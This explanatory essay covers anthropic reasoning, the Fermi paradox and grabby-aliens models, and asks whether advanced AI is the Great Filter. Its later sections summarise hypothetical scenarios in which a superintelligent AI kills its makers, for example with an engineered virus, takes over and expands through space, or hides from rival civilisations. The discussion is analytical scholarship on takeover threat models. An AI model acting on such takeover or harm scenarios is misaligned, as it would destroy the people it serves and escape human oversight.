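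SIA and FNC both favour a universe in which civilisations like ours arise often. But if they arise often and many of them expand, they will already have taken most of the places where we could have evolved. The two rules should therefore favour an intermediate rate of civilisations arising, which Neal calculated.

### A rate in the middle

Neal's model uses FNC and has five ingredients. In the table, $w$ stands for a point in space and time.

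| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p$ | the tiny chance that someone with exactly your memories arises, if no other species interferes |
| $M(w)$ | the relative density of species that reach our level at $w$; the actual density is $pM(w)$ |
| $A(w)$ | how well placed a species at $w$ is to interfere with us; zero if its light could not have reached us yet |
| $f$ | the factor that turns $A(w)$ into a probability of interference, $fA(w)$ |
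| $V$ | the total of $A(w)M(w)$ over all of space and time |

The same $p$ governs both your own existence and the density of other species, because whatever makes planets, life and intelligence likely here makes them likely elsewhere. The expected number of species that interfere with us is

$$\int fA(w)\,pM(w)\,dw=fpV$$

If these species arise independently of each other, the chance that none of them interferes is $e^{-fpV}$. The chance that someone like you exists is therefore

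$$P(\text{someone like you exists})=p\,e^{-fpV}$$

The first factor rises with $p$ and the second falls. Their product is highest at $p=1/(fV)$, where the expected number of interfering species, $fpV$, is 1. In the next table, $p$ varies while $f$ and $V$ stay fixed.

| Expected number of interfering species, $fpV$ | Chance that none interferes | Chance that someone like you exists, relative to the peak |
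|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.001 |

Neal concludes that the Fermi paradox should not surprise us. If we expect about one species to have interfered, finding that none did is not very unusual.

Neal's $f$ covers more than the expansion share, which is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. Your memories include no contact with aliens, so a species could rule out your existence by colonising the Earth, or just by making itself known before now. The value of $f$ depends on how long technological civilisations last, how easy interstellar travel is, and how often a species wants to communicate, explore or settle.

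### Why Neal's pessimism is mild

A higher $p$ produces more people like us as well as more rivals, whereas a higher $f$ produces only more interference. Our undisturbed existence is therefore always evidence for a lower $f$. Some of the reasons $f$ would be low are bad news for us, such as civilisations tending to destroy themselves.

To estimate how bad the news is, Neal treats $p$ and $f$ as products of many uncertain factors and follows one factor of each. The factor of $p$ might be the chance that single-celled life becomes multicellular, and the factor of $f$ might be the chance that a technological civilisation avoids destroying itself. Each factor has a bell-shaped prior on a logarithmic scale, with an average of 0.111 and a 95% range from about 0.04 to 0.25. The table gives the averages after applying FNC.

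| $V$ | One factor of $p$ (a step behind us) | One factor of $f$ (a step ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no interference possible) | 0.137 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

Without interference, FNC makes the steps behind us seem easier but doesn't change our estimate of the steps ahead. As interference becomes more important, the optimism about the past disappears and is replaced by some pessimism about the future. Neal finds this disturbing but much milder than the doomsday argument, which can make extinction seem almost certain. Neal also stresses that the pessimism comes from our observed lack of contact with anyone else, not from the number of people who might live in the future.

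### A weight of 1/*f*

Neal's prior for $p$ is fairly confident, with a 95% range that covers five powers of ten. Many people would say they know far less than that about how often civilisations arise. One way to express such ignorance is a log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold range of $p$ the same probability and so has a density proportional to $1/p$. Averaging Neal's formula over this prior gives a weight for each value of $f$:

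$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{p}\;p\,e^{-fpV}\,dp=\frac{1}{fV}$$

Since $V$ is the same for every $f$, each value of $f$ gets a weight of $1/f$. If $f$ is ten times smaller, the universe has room for ten times as many civilisations like ours before they crowd each other out.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, derive the same rule from SIA. In their model, some civilisations send self-copying spacecraft to other galaxies, and each occupies a sphere that grows at a constant speed. Civilisations interfere with others only by expanding, so here $f$ is just the expansion share. Grace's filter argument also fits the rule. If the one civilisation that expands is either the only one at our stage or one of 1,000, then $f$ is either $1$ or $1/1{,}000$, and the rule favours $f=1/1{,}000$ by 1,000 to 1.

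After the weighting, the expected value of $f$ is the harmonic mean of the prior, which is 1 divided by the average of $1/f$. If a forecaster thinks the expansion share is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, the weighting lowers its expected value from about 25% to about 1%. Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so the result depends mostly on how small the forecaster thinks $f$ might be.

| Prior | Average before | Average after weighting by $1/f$ |
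|---|---|---|
| Neal's prior for one factor of $f$ | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Log-uniform from 1% to 100% | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Log-uniform from 0.01% to 100% | 10.9% | 0.09% |
| Log-uniform from 0.0001% to 100% | 7.2% | 0.0014% |

The 9.0% in the top row is close to the 9.3% (with $V$ at 1) and 8.9% (with $V$ at 10) that Neal found using FNC and a different prior for $p$, so switching from FNC to SIA changes very little. The prior matters far more. Neal's factor and the log-uniform prior that starts at 0.01% have nearly the same average before the update, but their averages differ by a factor of about 100 after it.

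Neal's result also looks mild because it concerns a single factor whose value we supposedly know fairly well. Neal's prior for $f$ as a whole is much broader, with a 95% range covering three powers of ten. Weighting that prior by $1/f$ lowers its average about twentyfold.

The weight cannot grow without limit as $f$ shrinks, because civilisations can only be so common. Suppose at most 1,000 civilisations at our stage arose near enough and early enough to have reached us if they had all expanded. Once $f$ is well below 1 in 1,000, interference is already unlikely, so lowering $f$ further allows almost no additional civilisations to arise. With this limit, the average in the bottom row of the table is about 0.10% instead of 0.0014%. Olson and Ord likewise find that the update vanishes for someone who is sure from the start that expansion is too rare or too slow to matter.

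Timing can have the same effect. If civilisations are only now becoming common, as Armstrong suggested, few of them could have reached us already, and our undisturbed existence is only weak evidence about $f$. Olson and Ord's rule avoids this problem by allowing civilisations to appear at very high rates. To cover expansion shares down to 1 in 10,000 and speeds down to a tenth of the speed of light, the prior must include rates well above 10,000 civilisations per billion years in a cube a billion light years across. Olson and Ord consider this modest, since our supercluster has about 100,000 galaxies within half a billion light years.

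### Surviving and expanding

Olson and Ord argue that, under SIA, the low expansion share cannot come only from harmless causes, such as civilisations preferring to stay at home. If $f$ is the product of several independent chances, the weight $1/f$ is the product of their separate weights, so each chance is weighted by its reciprocal. One of these is the chance of surviving until expansion becomes possible. Every independent danger that all civilisations face therefore looks worse than it did before the weighting.

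How much worse the odds become depends on the prior for that danger. A forecaster might think that civilisations have either a 90% or a 50% chance of surviving, and that survivors have either a 50% or a 0.01% chance of expanding, with the two options in each pair equally likely. The 1/*f* rule lowers this forecaster's estimate of the chance of surviving from 70% to 64%, and of the chance that a survivor expands from 25% to 0.02%. The forecaster becomes almost sure that humanity will never spread through space, but remains fairly hopeful that it will survive.

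Another forecaster thinks the chance of surviving is either 90% or 1%. The same rule lowers this forecaster's overall estimate from about 46% to 2%. The rule makes people much more pessimistic about survival only if they already took seriously the idea that nearly every civilisation at our stage is doomed.

In this argument, machines that had replaced their makers would count as survivors. Like the universal doomsday argument, it does not cover dangers specific to Earth.

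### A test with spacecraft

Expansion speed also matters in Olson and Ord's model. A sphere that grows half as fast has an eighth of the volume, so slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. SIA therefore gives each possible speed $v$ a weight of $1/v^3$. Under SIA, someone who initially thinks the top practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% confident of the lower figure.

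Olson and Ord propose to test this engineering prediction. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to another star, aims for 20% of the speed of light. Under SIA, they expect the project to meet frustrating difficulties. If much higher speeds began to look practical, they would conclude that something was wrong with their cosmology or with SIA, and would also distrust the prediction of greater danger to humanity.

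The test is weaker than it looks, because the fact that we see no expanding civilisations undoes most of the prediction. If expansion is slow, SIA implies that there are many expanding civilisations, and their light should have reached us long before they could. Olson and Ord show that if a search certain to notice every such civilisation found none, the odds on speed would return to exactly where they started. If astronomers would have noticed only one in ten, finding none still lowers the probability of slow expansion from 99.9% to 88%. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction of these civilisations present observations would have revealed, so it is unclear how strongly SIA predicts low speeds given what we have already observed.

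A search of the sky that finds nothing does not reduce the pessimism about $f$, because it has the same effect as a larger $V$, and $V$ drops out of the weight on $f$. The pessimism would reverse if humanity began to expand, because the probability of that is $f$, which cancels the $1/f$. Olson and Ord remark that by then the better estimate would apply to other civilisations and come too late to guide our own.

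### How full the universe might be

An earlier paper, *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020), which uses SIA and FNC interchangeably, calculates how likely we are to see an expanding civilisation. If civilisations expand at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light, the chance that at least one is visible is $1-v^3$, and the expected number visible is $1/v^3-1$. At half the speed of light, the chance is 87.5% and the expected number is seven. At 90% of the speed of light, the chance falls to 27%, because a very fast civilisation arrives soon after its light does.

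Someone who accepted SIA and assumed the lower of these speeds would therefore have given an empty sky only a one-in-eight chance before looking. Seeing one is mildly surprising but doesn't refute those assumptions. Olson nevertheless regards SIA as the weakest part of the argument. The results hardly depend on the details of cosmology or the width of the prior, which Olson takes as a sign of how much SIA assumes.

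In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) reaches Neal's curve with a deliberately simple model. Each galaxy has some small chance of launching a wave of self-copying machines, which makes every galaxy it reaches unsuitable for observers like us. If the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by today. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. Filling 99.9% of the universe instead of half takes only ten times as many launches.

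Kipping assumes that people like us arise in proportion to the launch rate $\lambda$. The number of them in places no wave has reached is then proportional to $\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$, where $k$ depends on the speed and starting date of the waves. This is Neal's formula in different notation. The number peaks at $k\lambda=1$, when waves have reached about 63% of the universe.

That figure would produce the most people like us, but it isn't a forecast. With a log-uniform prior on the launch rate, SIA makes every filled fraction from 0% to 100% equally likely, so the average is 50%. The calculation also doesn't determine how often civilisations like ours succeed, because a half-full universe could contain a few civilisations that nearly all expand or many that nearly all fail. Weighting by $1/f$ favours the second case.

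SSA gives a very different result. As Kipping points out, an infinite universe always has some empty regions, and observers like us will find themselves in one however full the rest is. Suppose the expected number of interfering civilisations is equally likely beforehand to be 0.01, 1 or 100. SIA and FNC give these values probabilities of 3%, 97% and practically zero. Under SSA, with a reference class of people at our stage in unoccupied regions, each remains at one third, provided the universe is big enough to contain such people in every case.

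### Are we early?

Under SSA, our date of arrival is further evidence. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the "hard steps" model of evolution, which Hanson had illustrated with the burglar and his locks. With $n$ hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that lasts five billion.

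Most stars outlive the Sun. Red dwarfs, which are small and dim, can last for trillions of years. If their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, which would make us strangely early. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would arise after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

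"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains our early arrival with a deadline. If expanding, or "grabby", civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves in an empty region must do so before then, and our date is no longer unusual. The paper treats our date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin, even if humanity never becomes one. From this date, the number of hard steps in evolution and the absence of visible aliens, it estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

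Hanson and colleagues assume that civilisations which never expand last a million years on average. On that assumption, our galaxy can have had even one other such civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations go on to expand. For one to exist there now, the limit is about one in ten million. They therefore conclude that the more hopeful we are of finding such civilisations, the lower we should rate humanity's chance of expanding.

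The number of hard steps is very uncertain. If all of them happened on Earth, the average gap between them should roughly equal both the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable and the time life took to appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate four steps from the time left, about 1.1 billion years, and twelve from life's appearance within about 0.4 billion years. They use six as a cautious middle estimate.

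Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether our evolution involved any hard steps. Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983 because humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. He saw no reason for the time intelligence takes to evolve to be similar to the Sun's lifetime, unless intelligence normally takes far longer than any star allows and we are one of the rare successes. Mills and colleagues defend the rival view that each step had to wait until the Earth's environment was suitable.

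They do not claim to have refuted the older model. They agree that the five most popular candidates, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.8 billion years apart, as the model predicts. But if they are right, the factor of a million for long-lived planets disappears, along with much of the puzzle about our early arrival.

The weight of $1/f$ would still hold, since its derivation makes no assumption about hard steps. Kipping leaves them out of the model partly because of Mills and colleagues' criticism. Good evidence that civilisations arise easily would make estimates under SIA and FNC more pessimistic, because $p$ would no longer be unknown. Suppose we learned that 1,000 civilisations at our stage had arisen near enough and early enough to reach us if they all expanded. The weight on $f$ would be $e^{-1{,}000f}$, which favours an expansion share of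 0.1% over one of 1% by about 8,000 to 1. Weighting by $1/f$ favours it by only 10 to 1.

### The chance that we are alone

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares the rules in the most detail. Its model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of hard steps, how long planets can remain habitable, the expansion share and the speed of expansion. It takes into account when humanity arrived, the age of the Earth and the absence of visible expanding civilisations. The table shows the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe, for three priors about how easily intelligent life arises. These figures assume that nobody simulates people like us.

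| Prior | SIA | SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | SSA, all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life arises easily | below 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Balanced | below 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Life arises with difficulty | below 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The choice of rule matters much more here than the choice of prior. Under SIA, other civilisations almost certainly exist and will eventually occupy much of the space we could reach. Lukas Finnveden found in 2019 that SIA supports the existence of expanding civilisations in our future, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has since confirmed both this and the 1/*f* rule. But it assumes that at least 1% of civilisations at our stage expand, which excludes the very small fractions that produce the most severe pessimism.

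One simulated history that fits our observations especially well illustrates what SIA predicts. About 2.5% of civilisations at our stage go on to expand, and about 7,000 do so in a volume the size of the observable universe. They already occupy 22% of that volume and travel at 80% of the speed of light. Even so, we would probably wait about 1.5 billion years to see one, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in 20 million. So although SIA predicts a crowded universe, it implies almost no danger of conquest in any period that matters to people alive now.

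The results under SSA contradict Hanson and colleagues, who also use SSA-style reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they switched reference classes partway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as the Earth, among which we are not especially early. To show that we are early, they compared us with all civilisations, including those on long-lived planets. But in that larger class, if long-lived planets are common, our early date is evidence that there are few hard steps. Many hard steps and many long-lived planets would together make us very unusual, so under SSA we should doubt that combination before using aliens to explain our early date.

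SSA allows a simpler explanation, which is that planets around red dwarfs cannot support intelligent life. We would then be fairly typical even if we were alone in the universe. The Center on Long-Term Risk tested this explanation with a prior that gave only a 0.3% chance that no planet remains habitable for more than ten billion years. Under SSA, that chance rose to 55%, and the chance that we are alone was still 58%.

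The explanation fails if red dwarf planets turn out to be habitable. When the model excluded any limit on habitability shorter than 30 billion years and used broad priors for everything else, the chance that we are alone was 59%. Leaving out the apparent emptiness of the sky, and using only the fact that no civilisation has reached us, lowered it to 40%. If we were certain that very long-lived planets can support advanced life, expanding civilisations would be the more likely explanation of our date even under SSA. Under SIA, the same discovery would hardly matter, because expanding civilisations are already nearly certain to exist.

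## Could advanced AI be the Great Filter?

Advanced AI looks like a good candidate for a late filter because any species with computers might eventually build machines more capable than itself. Bailey raised the possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), a paper for the intelligence community. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Garrett argues in detail that AI usually ends civilisations before they can settle other planets.

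### Too fast for the rockets

Garrett describes two ways this could happen. While AI is still less capable than its makers, rival groups will turn it into weapons, and machines that make military decisions very quickly could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent AI might come to see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space. It could then kill them, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

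A species living on several planets would be safer, because a disaster on one might spare the others. But Garrett thinks AI could surpass humans within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth may take many decades or centuries. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, whereas space travel also has to overcome limits on energy and materials and the harsh conditions of space. If other species develop in the same order, nearly all will face superintelligence while they still live on one planet.

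Garrett infers that civilisations typically send out detectable radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, the Drake equation has one such civilisation appearing in the galaxy about every hundred years. If each lasts $L$ years, the number at any one time is

$$N\approx 0.01\times L$$

which is only one or two. It is then no surprise that radio searches have found nothing. If civilisations lasted a million years, there would be about 10,000 of them.

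This explains the lack of radio signals better than it explains why nobody has settled the galaxy. At one civilisation per century, 50 million would have appeared in the past five billion years. For even a 50% chance that none expanded, each must have had only about a one in 70 million chance of expanding. Machines that outlived their makers could still expand, and Garrett acknowledges that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. The claim therefore requires that disasters destroy the machines too, or that the machines never leave home.

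### Why a hostile AI should be visible

Hanson made this objection in passing when discussing the disaster that might lie ahead of us: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (Lewis, 2012) develops the point. An AI that kills its makers and then spreads through space has passed the filter. If 1% of Garrett's 50 million civilisations had built such an AI, half a million machine civilisations would have begun to expand in our galaxy, and at least one would almost certainly have reached Earth.

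Astronomers have looked for signs of such machines. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around a star, would give off waste heat as infrared light. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) reports that several searches have found no Dyson spheres, although dust around a star can look similar. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, cites a survey that looked for galaxies full of such machines and found no obvious cases.

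Lewis concludes that two common beliefs conflict: that the filter is ahead of us, and that AI normally takes over and expands. If the first is true, many civilisations have reached our stage, so very few of them can have produced an expanding AI. If the second is true, very few civilisations can have reached our stage, so the filter is mostly behind us. Even then, humanity could be in great danger. Lewis mentions the possibility that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. In that case we would see an empty sky even though we faced a 90% chance of disaster.

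Some readers of Lewis's post doubt that we would see an expanding AI before it reached us. If it crossed the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its launch. A young civilisation probably wouldn't be watching during those years. Another reader replies that if such AIs were common, they would have taken most of the galaxy long ago, so most civilisations that see an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. High speed also doesn't explain why the machines left the Earth alone for 4.5 billion years.

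Another comment compares the objection to dismissing the risk from giant asteroids because none has wiped us out yet. This is the anthropic shadow again, but under SIA and FNC, the fact that no alien AI prevented us from existing is still evidence against such AIs being common.

### An AI explosion needs the whole filter behind us

Grace had already combined the visibility objection with SIA in 2010. In Grace's argument, an "AI explosion" is rapid growth in AI's power that ends with AI remaking the reachable universe to suit its goals.

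1. If we are about to cause an AI explosion, our star is about to pass the entire Great Filter.
2. No earlier civilisation close enough to affect us can have caused one, because our part of the universe would look very different.
3. If civilisations at our stage usually cause AI explosions, hardly any others can have reached our stage. Practically the whole filter is then behind us.
4. The empty sky shows that the filter as a whole is very strong, which is some evidence for strong steps both behind us and ahead of us. An AI explosion requires the steps ahead to be weak, so it becomes less likely.
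5. SIA favours hypotheses with more civilisations at our stage. It therefore lowers the odds of an AI explosion again, by a factor equal to the extra filtering that the explosion requires in our past.

The fifth step usually has a much larger effect than the fourth. Suppose a forecaster who has already accounted for the empty sky is unsure which of four outcomes is typical for civilisations at our stage. Our region of space contains only one such civilisation if they typically expand, but 1,000 if they typically don't.

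| Typical outcome | Before SIA | Civilisations at our stage | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover followed by expansion | 40% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Expansion directed by the makers | 20% | 1 | 0.05% |
| AI disaster that leaves nothing expanding | 10% | 1,000 | 25% |
| Anything else without expansion | 30% | 1,000 | 75% |

Grace stresses that the argument applies to good and bad expansion alike. Both fall by the same factor, so a takeover is still twice as likely as the makers to be behind any expansion. The probability of an AI disaster that leaves nothing expanding rises from 10% to 25%. (Under SSA, the result depends on whether machines belong to the reference class.)

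Carl Shulman, who wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* with Bostrom, raised several doubts about this kind of argument in forum debates. One is that the empty sky has little bearing on AI unless one accepts SIA. For someone who already thinks intelligence is probably rare, the empty sky mostly strengthens that belief, which is not evidence of what an AI built on Earth would do. The filter is a strong argument against an AI explosion only under SIA, which nearly rules out the possibility that intelligence is rare.

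Shulman also asks why it should matter to the filter whether alien AIs are friendly to their makers, any more than whether the aliens have scales or feathers. Friendly and unfriendly AIs could both colonise space or destroy themselves. Shulman allows an exception if one kind is much more likely than the other to do either. This exception limits Grace's claim that SIA treats expansion by both kinds alike.

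Suppose hostile AIs always expand, but civilisations that keep control of their AI expand only 1% of the time. Suppose also that the share of civilisations that lose control is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. About 90% of civilisations expand if the share is 90%, and about 11% if it is 10%. The 1/*f* rule then makes the 10% figure about 8 times as likely as the 90% figure, and the chance of losing control falls from 50% to 19%. If both kinds of civilisation were equally likely to expand, the chance would stay at 50%.

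### Disasters that would leave nothing to expand

In the discussion of Lewis's post, Shulman couldn't think of any writer who had seriously proposed AI as the explanation for the empty sky. Shulman called the idea "pretty absurd on its face" because it replaces one unlikely coincidence, that every biological civilisation declines to colonise the galaxy, with another, that every machine civilisation declines to. Garrett has since proposed it, but Shulman's objection still limits which AI disasters could explain the empty sky.

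The most straightforward case is a war or an engineered disease that kills everyone before machines can keep running without people. Garrett's nuclear war could be an example. A superintelligent AI that released the virus would presumably survive, so the virus would act as a filter only if people released it, perhaps with AI's help, while their machines still needed them for power and repairs. Either disaster would have to happen after AI makes it possible to kill everyone but before AI can run an industrial economy alone.

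If that period lasts 50 years, stopping all but one in 70 million civilisations would take about a 30% risk of extinction every year, on every inhabited planet. A war would not count if its survivors could rebuild. Differences between species make the explanation even less plausible. If just one species in a million were cautious enough to have a 50% chance of surviving, about 25 of Garrett's 50 million civilisations would have survived.

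An AI might also take over and then break down. It might kill its makers before it could replace their labour, or several AIs might destroy one another. Turchin, commenting on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), agrees that an AI could halt for many reasons but denies that this explains why we see no alien civilizations. Before it broke down, the AI could have sent out self-copying probes that kept working without it. For breakdowns to be the explanation, they would almost always have to happen before the first successful launch.

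An AI might also survive indefinitely without leaving its home solar system. One of Lewis's readers imagines an AI whose goal is to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts, and which would have no obvious use for other stars. Another reader replies that if probes took few resources, the AI might still send them to guard against anything that could spoil the result. An AI with a limited goal can still have reason to seek more resources to be more certain of achieving it.

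Fear of older civilisations could keep AIs at home too. A commenter models this as a game with 100 players in separate rooms, one of whom is the strongest without knowing it. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, everyone else who hid also gets a small prize, and everyone who expanded gets nothing. When all the others hide, a player who hides is sure of the small prize, and one who expands has a 1 in 100 chance of the large one. Hiding is better on average only if the large prize is worth less than 100 small ones. If the small prize is one star and the large prize is the galaxy, with its roughly 100 billion stars, an AI that valued every star equally would expand even if it had a million rivals. Hiding makes sense for an AI that gains little from more than one star, or that cares much more about avoiding destruction than about growing.

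Some civilisations may well meet each of these outcomes. Together they could make a substantial late filter, but it is hard to believe that they stop all but one civilisation in 70 million. The requirement is so severe because Garrett starts with optimistic figures for life and intelligence, while noting that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If civilisations are a million times rarer than in the optimistic case, only about 50 have appeared in the galaxy in the past five billion years. If each had a 99% chance of disaster without expansion, the galaxy would be empty 61% of the time. In that case AI could be very dangerous everywhere, but the early steps would still account for most of the filter.

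### Would machines want the galaxy?

According to the forum post *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, Rees and Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not be subject to the laws of evolution, and so might have no drive to spread. The post argues in response that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would be unlikely to then lose all interest in expanding. It concludes that either advanced AI destroys itself along with its makers or humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far, and it favours the second explanation.

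Sergey Popov proposed a different kind of filter in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. As Ivliev describes it, Popov expects civilisations to hand more and more of their largest decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for their members. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would have no reason to do it. This filter need not involve a disaster, since the AI's makers might live comfortably at home under its guidance.

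Ivliev accepts that AI might reject projects undertaken for prestige but argues that it could have other reasons to expand. What is rational depends on one's goals, and an AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge has reason to keep copies near other stars. Ivliev expresses this as a simple condition:

$$pV>c$$

Here $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, $V$ is the value the civilisation puts on surviving, and $c$ is the cost of a backup. Ivliev estimates that launching a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light would take about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large solar collector in space could supply in a few hours. A programme sending one probe a year and lasting about 10,000 years would reach every star within 100 light years, and probes that built a few copies of themselves could go much further.

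The condition assumes that the backup works and that the AI cares about something a backup would protect. An AI that wanted only to complete a task on its home planet could have a $V$ close to zero. But Ivliev's argument requires only a few AIs to choose expansion, which is a much weaker requirement than Popov's that nearly all choose against it, especially since AIs built by different species would probably have different goals.

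Ellery also argues that building self-copying probes is rational. A long-lived species will eventually have to leave its dying star, and even a species that fears its neighbours has reason to find out where they are. Ellery adds that these probes need a capable AI to run them. Advanced AI might therefore remove one of the main obstacles to expansion around the same time that it threatens the people who built it.

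This is why Ivliev places the filter slightly later than Garrett does, just before self-extending industry in space, which Ivliev guesses is 50 to 200 years away for us. Civilisations that build such industry will usually send something to other stars, so the lack of any known alien probe suggests that no old civilisation near us ever built it. Ivliev thinks the combined difficulty of controlling AI, governing technology and building industry in space may be the reason. But as Ivliev acknowledges, the same evidence would fit a galaxy in which life or intelligence is very rare, so it doesn't show that AI stopped anyone.

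The evidence is also incomplete. Ivliev expects successful expansion to be hard to detect, because searches for waste heat would miss small probes that are dormant most of the time and avoid planets with life. Ivliev recommends looking for such probes on the Moon and in stable orbits around the Sun. Ellery suggests checking lunar rocks for unusual ratios of elements such as thorium and neodymium, which could be left over from nuclear reactors built by a probe. Until someone does these searches thoroughly, the lack of detections is much weaker evidence against probes that only visit stars than against machines that use stars up.

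Grace's argument would also not apply to quiet expansion, because SIA does not count against machines that are hard to see and leave inhabited planets alone. Suppose the forecaster in the table moves 1 percentage point from the last row to a new outcome, an AI takeover followed by quiet expansion. After applying SIA, that outcome has a probability of 2.5%, making it 25 times as likely as a takeover followed by visible expansion. Even the initial 1% is doubtful, because the AI would have to destroy its own makers and then carefully spare other inhabited planets.

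## Does the AI transition lie ahead of us, or could we be simulated after it?

If advanced AI leads to a civilisation that fills the galaxy, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after the transition, whether machines or their makers run that civilisation. We seem to live just before it. One explanation is that no such civilisation will arise. Another is that somebody has to come first, and by chance it is us. Or perhaps the transition has already happened and we live in a simulation made afterwards, a computer model of the past so detailed that the people in it have experiences like ours.

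### One person in a hundred million

*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (Olum, 2004) estimates what share of people alive now belong to civilisations as small as ours. According to cosmic inflation theory, on which the early universe expanded extremely fast, space is probably infinite. If it is, civilisations of every kind exist somewhere, including some billions of years older than ours. If one of these has settled a billion planets in its galaxy, with 10 billion people on each, it has 10¹⁹ people. Even if 90% of existing civilisations are still as small as ours, only about one person in 100 million belongs to a small one. Some civilisations may also have spread to other galaxies or captured most of their stars' energy, which could lower the share to one in a billion or less. Under SSA, we should therefore expect with great confidence to belong to a huge civilisation,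 but we apparently do not.

Olum considers several ways to resolve the problem and finds most of them unsatisfactory. One is to treat ourselves as a typical civilisation instead of as typical people. But someone who joins an experiment with equally many groups of 10 and of 1,000 should expect to be in a large group, and discussing it with the other members would not change that. Another is to exclude people in large civilisations because they no longer wonder about the size of civilisations. By the same logic, physicists who had not yet found the Higgs particle in 2004 should have excluded every civilisation that had already found it, and they could then have learned nothing about its mass from their failed searches.

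Olum thinks the best explanation may be a series of obstacles. If only one civilisation in ten survives nuclear war, one in ten of those survives its next dangerous technology, and so on through nine such steps, only one in a billion becomes large. Olum admits this is a stretch. Some of the suggested steps are not disasters, such as a civilisation deciding to stay at home or merging into a single individual.

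### Early by chance

*Anthropic reasoning does not conflict with observation*, a reply by Ho and Monton (2004), denies that there is anything to explain. Their example is Barb, who measures her home at 917.354628 square feet. Fewer than one person in a billion has a home of exactly that size, but Barb has no reason to doubt her tape measure, because any result would have been equally improbable. An improbable observation counts against a theory only if a rival theory makes it more probable.

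This is correct, but it doesn't remove the puzzle, because we have a rival theory that would make our position much more likely, while Barb has no such theory for her floor area. Suppose a forecaster gives one chance in 10,000 to the theory that practically every civilisation stays small. Under SSA, our position is about 100 million times as likely if that theory is true, so the forecaster should then favour it by about 10,000 to 1.

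Another reply, *Too Early?*, argues that the universe is still too young for Olum's conflict to arise. That could help someone who counts only people alive now. But Olum points out that counting everyone who will ever live makes the conflict worse, since large civilisations will generally keep growing.

SIA and FNC leave the forecaster's probability at one in 10,000, as they did with the doomsday argument, provided civilisations at our stage are equally common on both theories. Chance can then adequately explain why we are early, as long as nobody simulates people like us.

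### Living at the turning point

We also seem to live at an unusually important time. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, builds a new doomsday argument on this, replacing birth rank with importance. A person's importance is how much the most consequential action open to them could be expected to change the total value of human history, for better or worse. If humanity is in a dangerous period that a very long safe one could follow, people alive now are extremely important, because even a tiny change in extinction risk affects everyone who might come later.

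Suppose 10 billion people live during the dangerous period, and humanity will have either 100 billion members in total or 100 trillion. Those 10 billion make up 10% of everyone in the shorter history and 0.01% of everyone in the longer one. Under SSA, being one of them favours the shorter history by 1,000 to 1, which raises its probability from 5% to 98%.

Mogensen accepts that SIA can cancel the usual doomsday argument, but not the argument from importance. On his account, the thought "I am here now" already cancels the extra probability that SIA gives the longer history, because it picks out a place that exactly one person occupies in either case. The thought also implies that you were born before anyone who exists only in the longer history, so learning your exact birth rank gives you no further evidence about which history is real. But it leaves open how important you are, so Mogensen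 concludes that your importance is new evidence for an early end.

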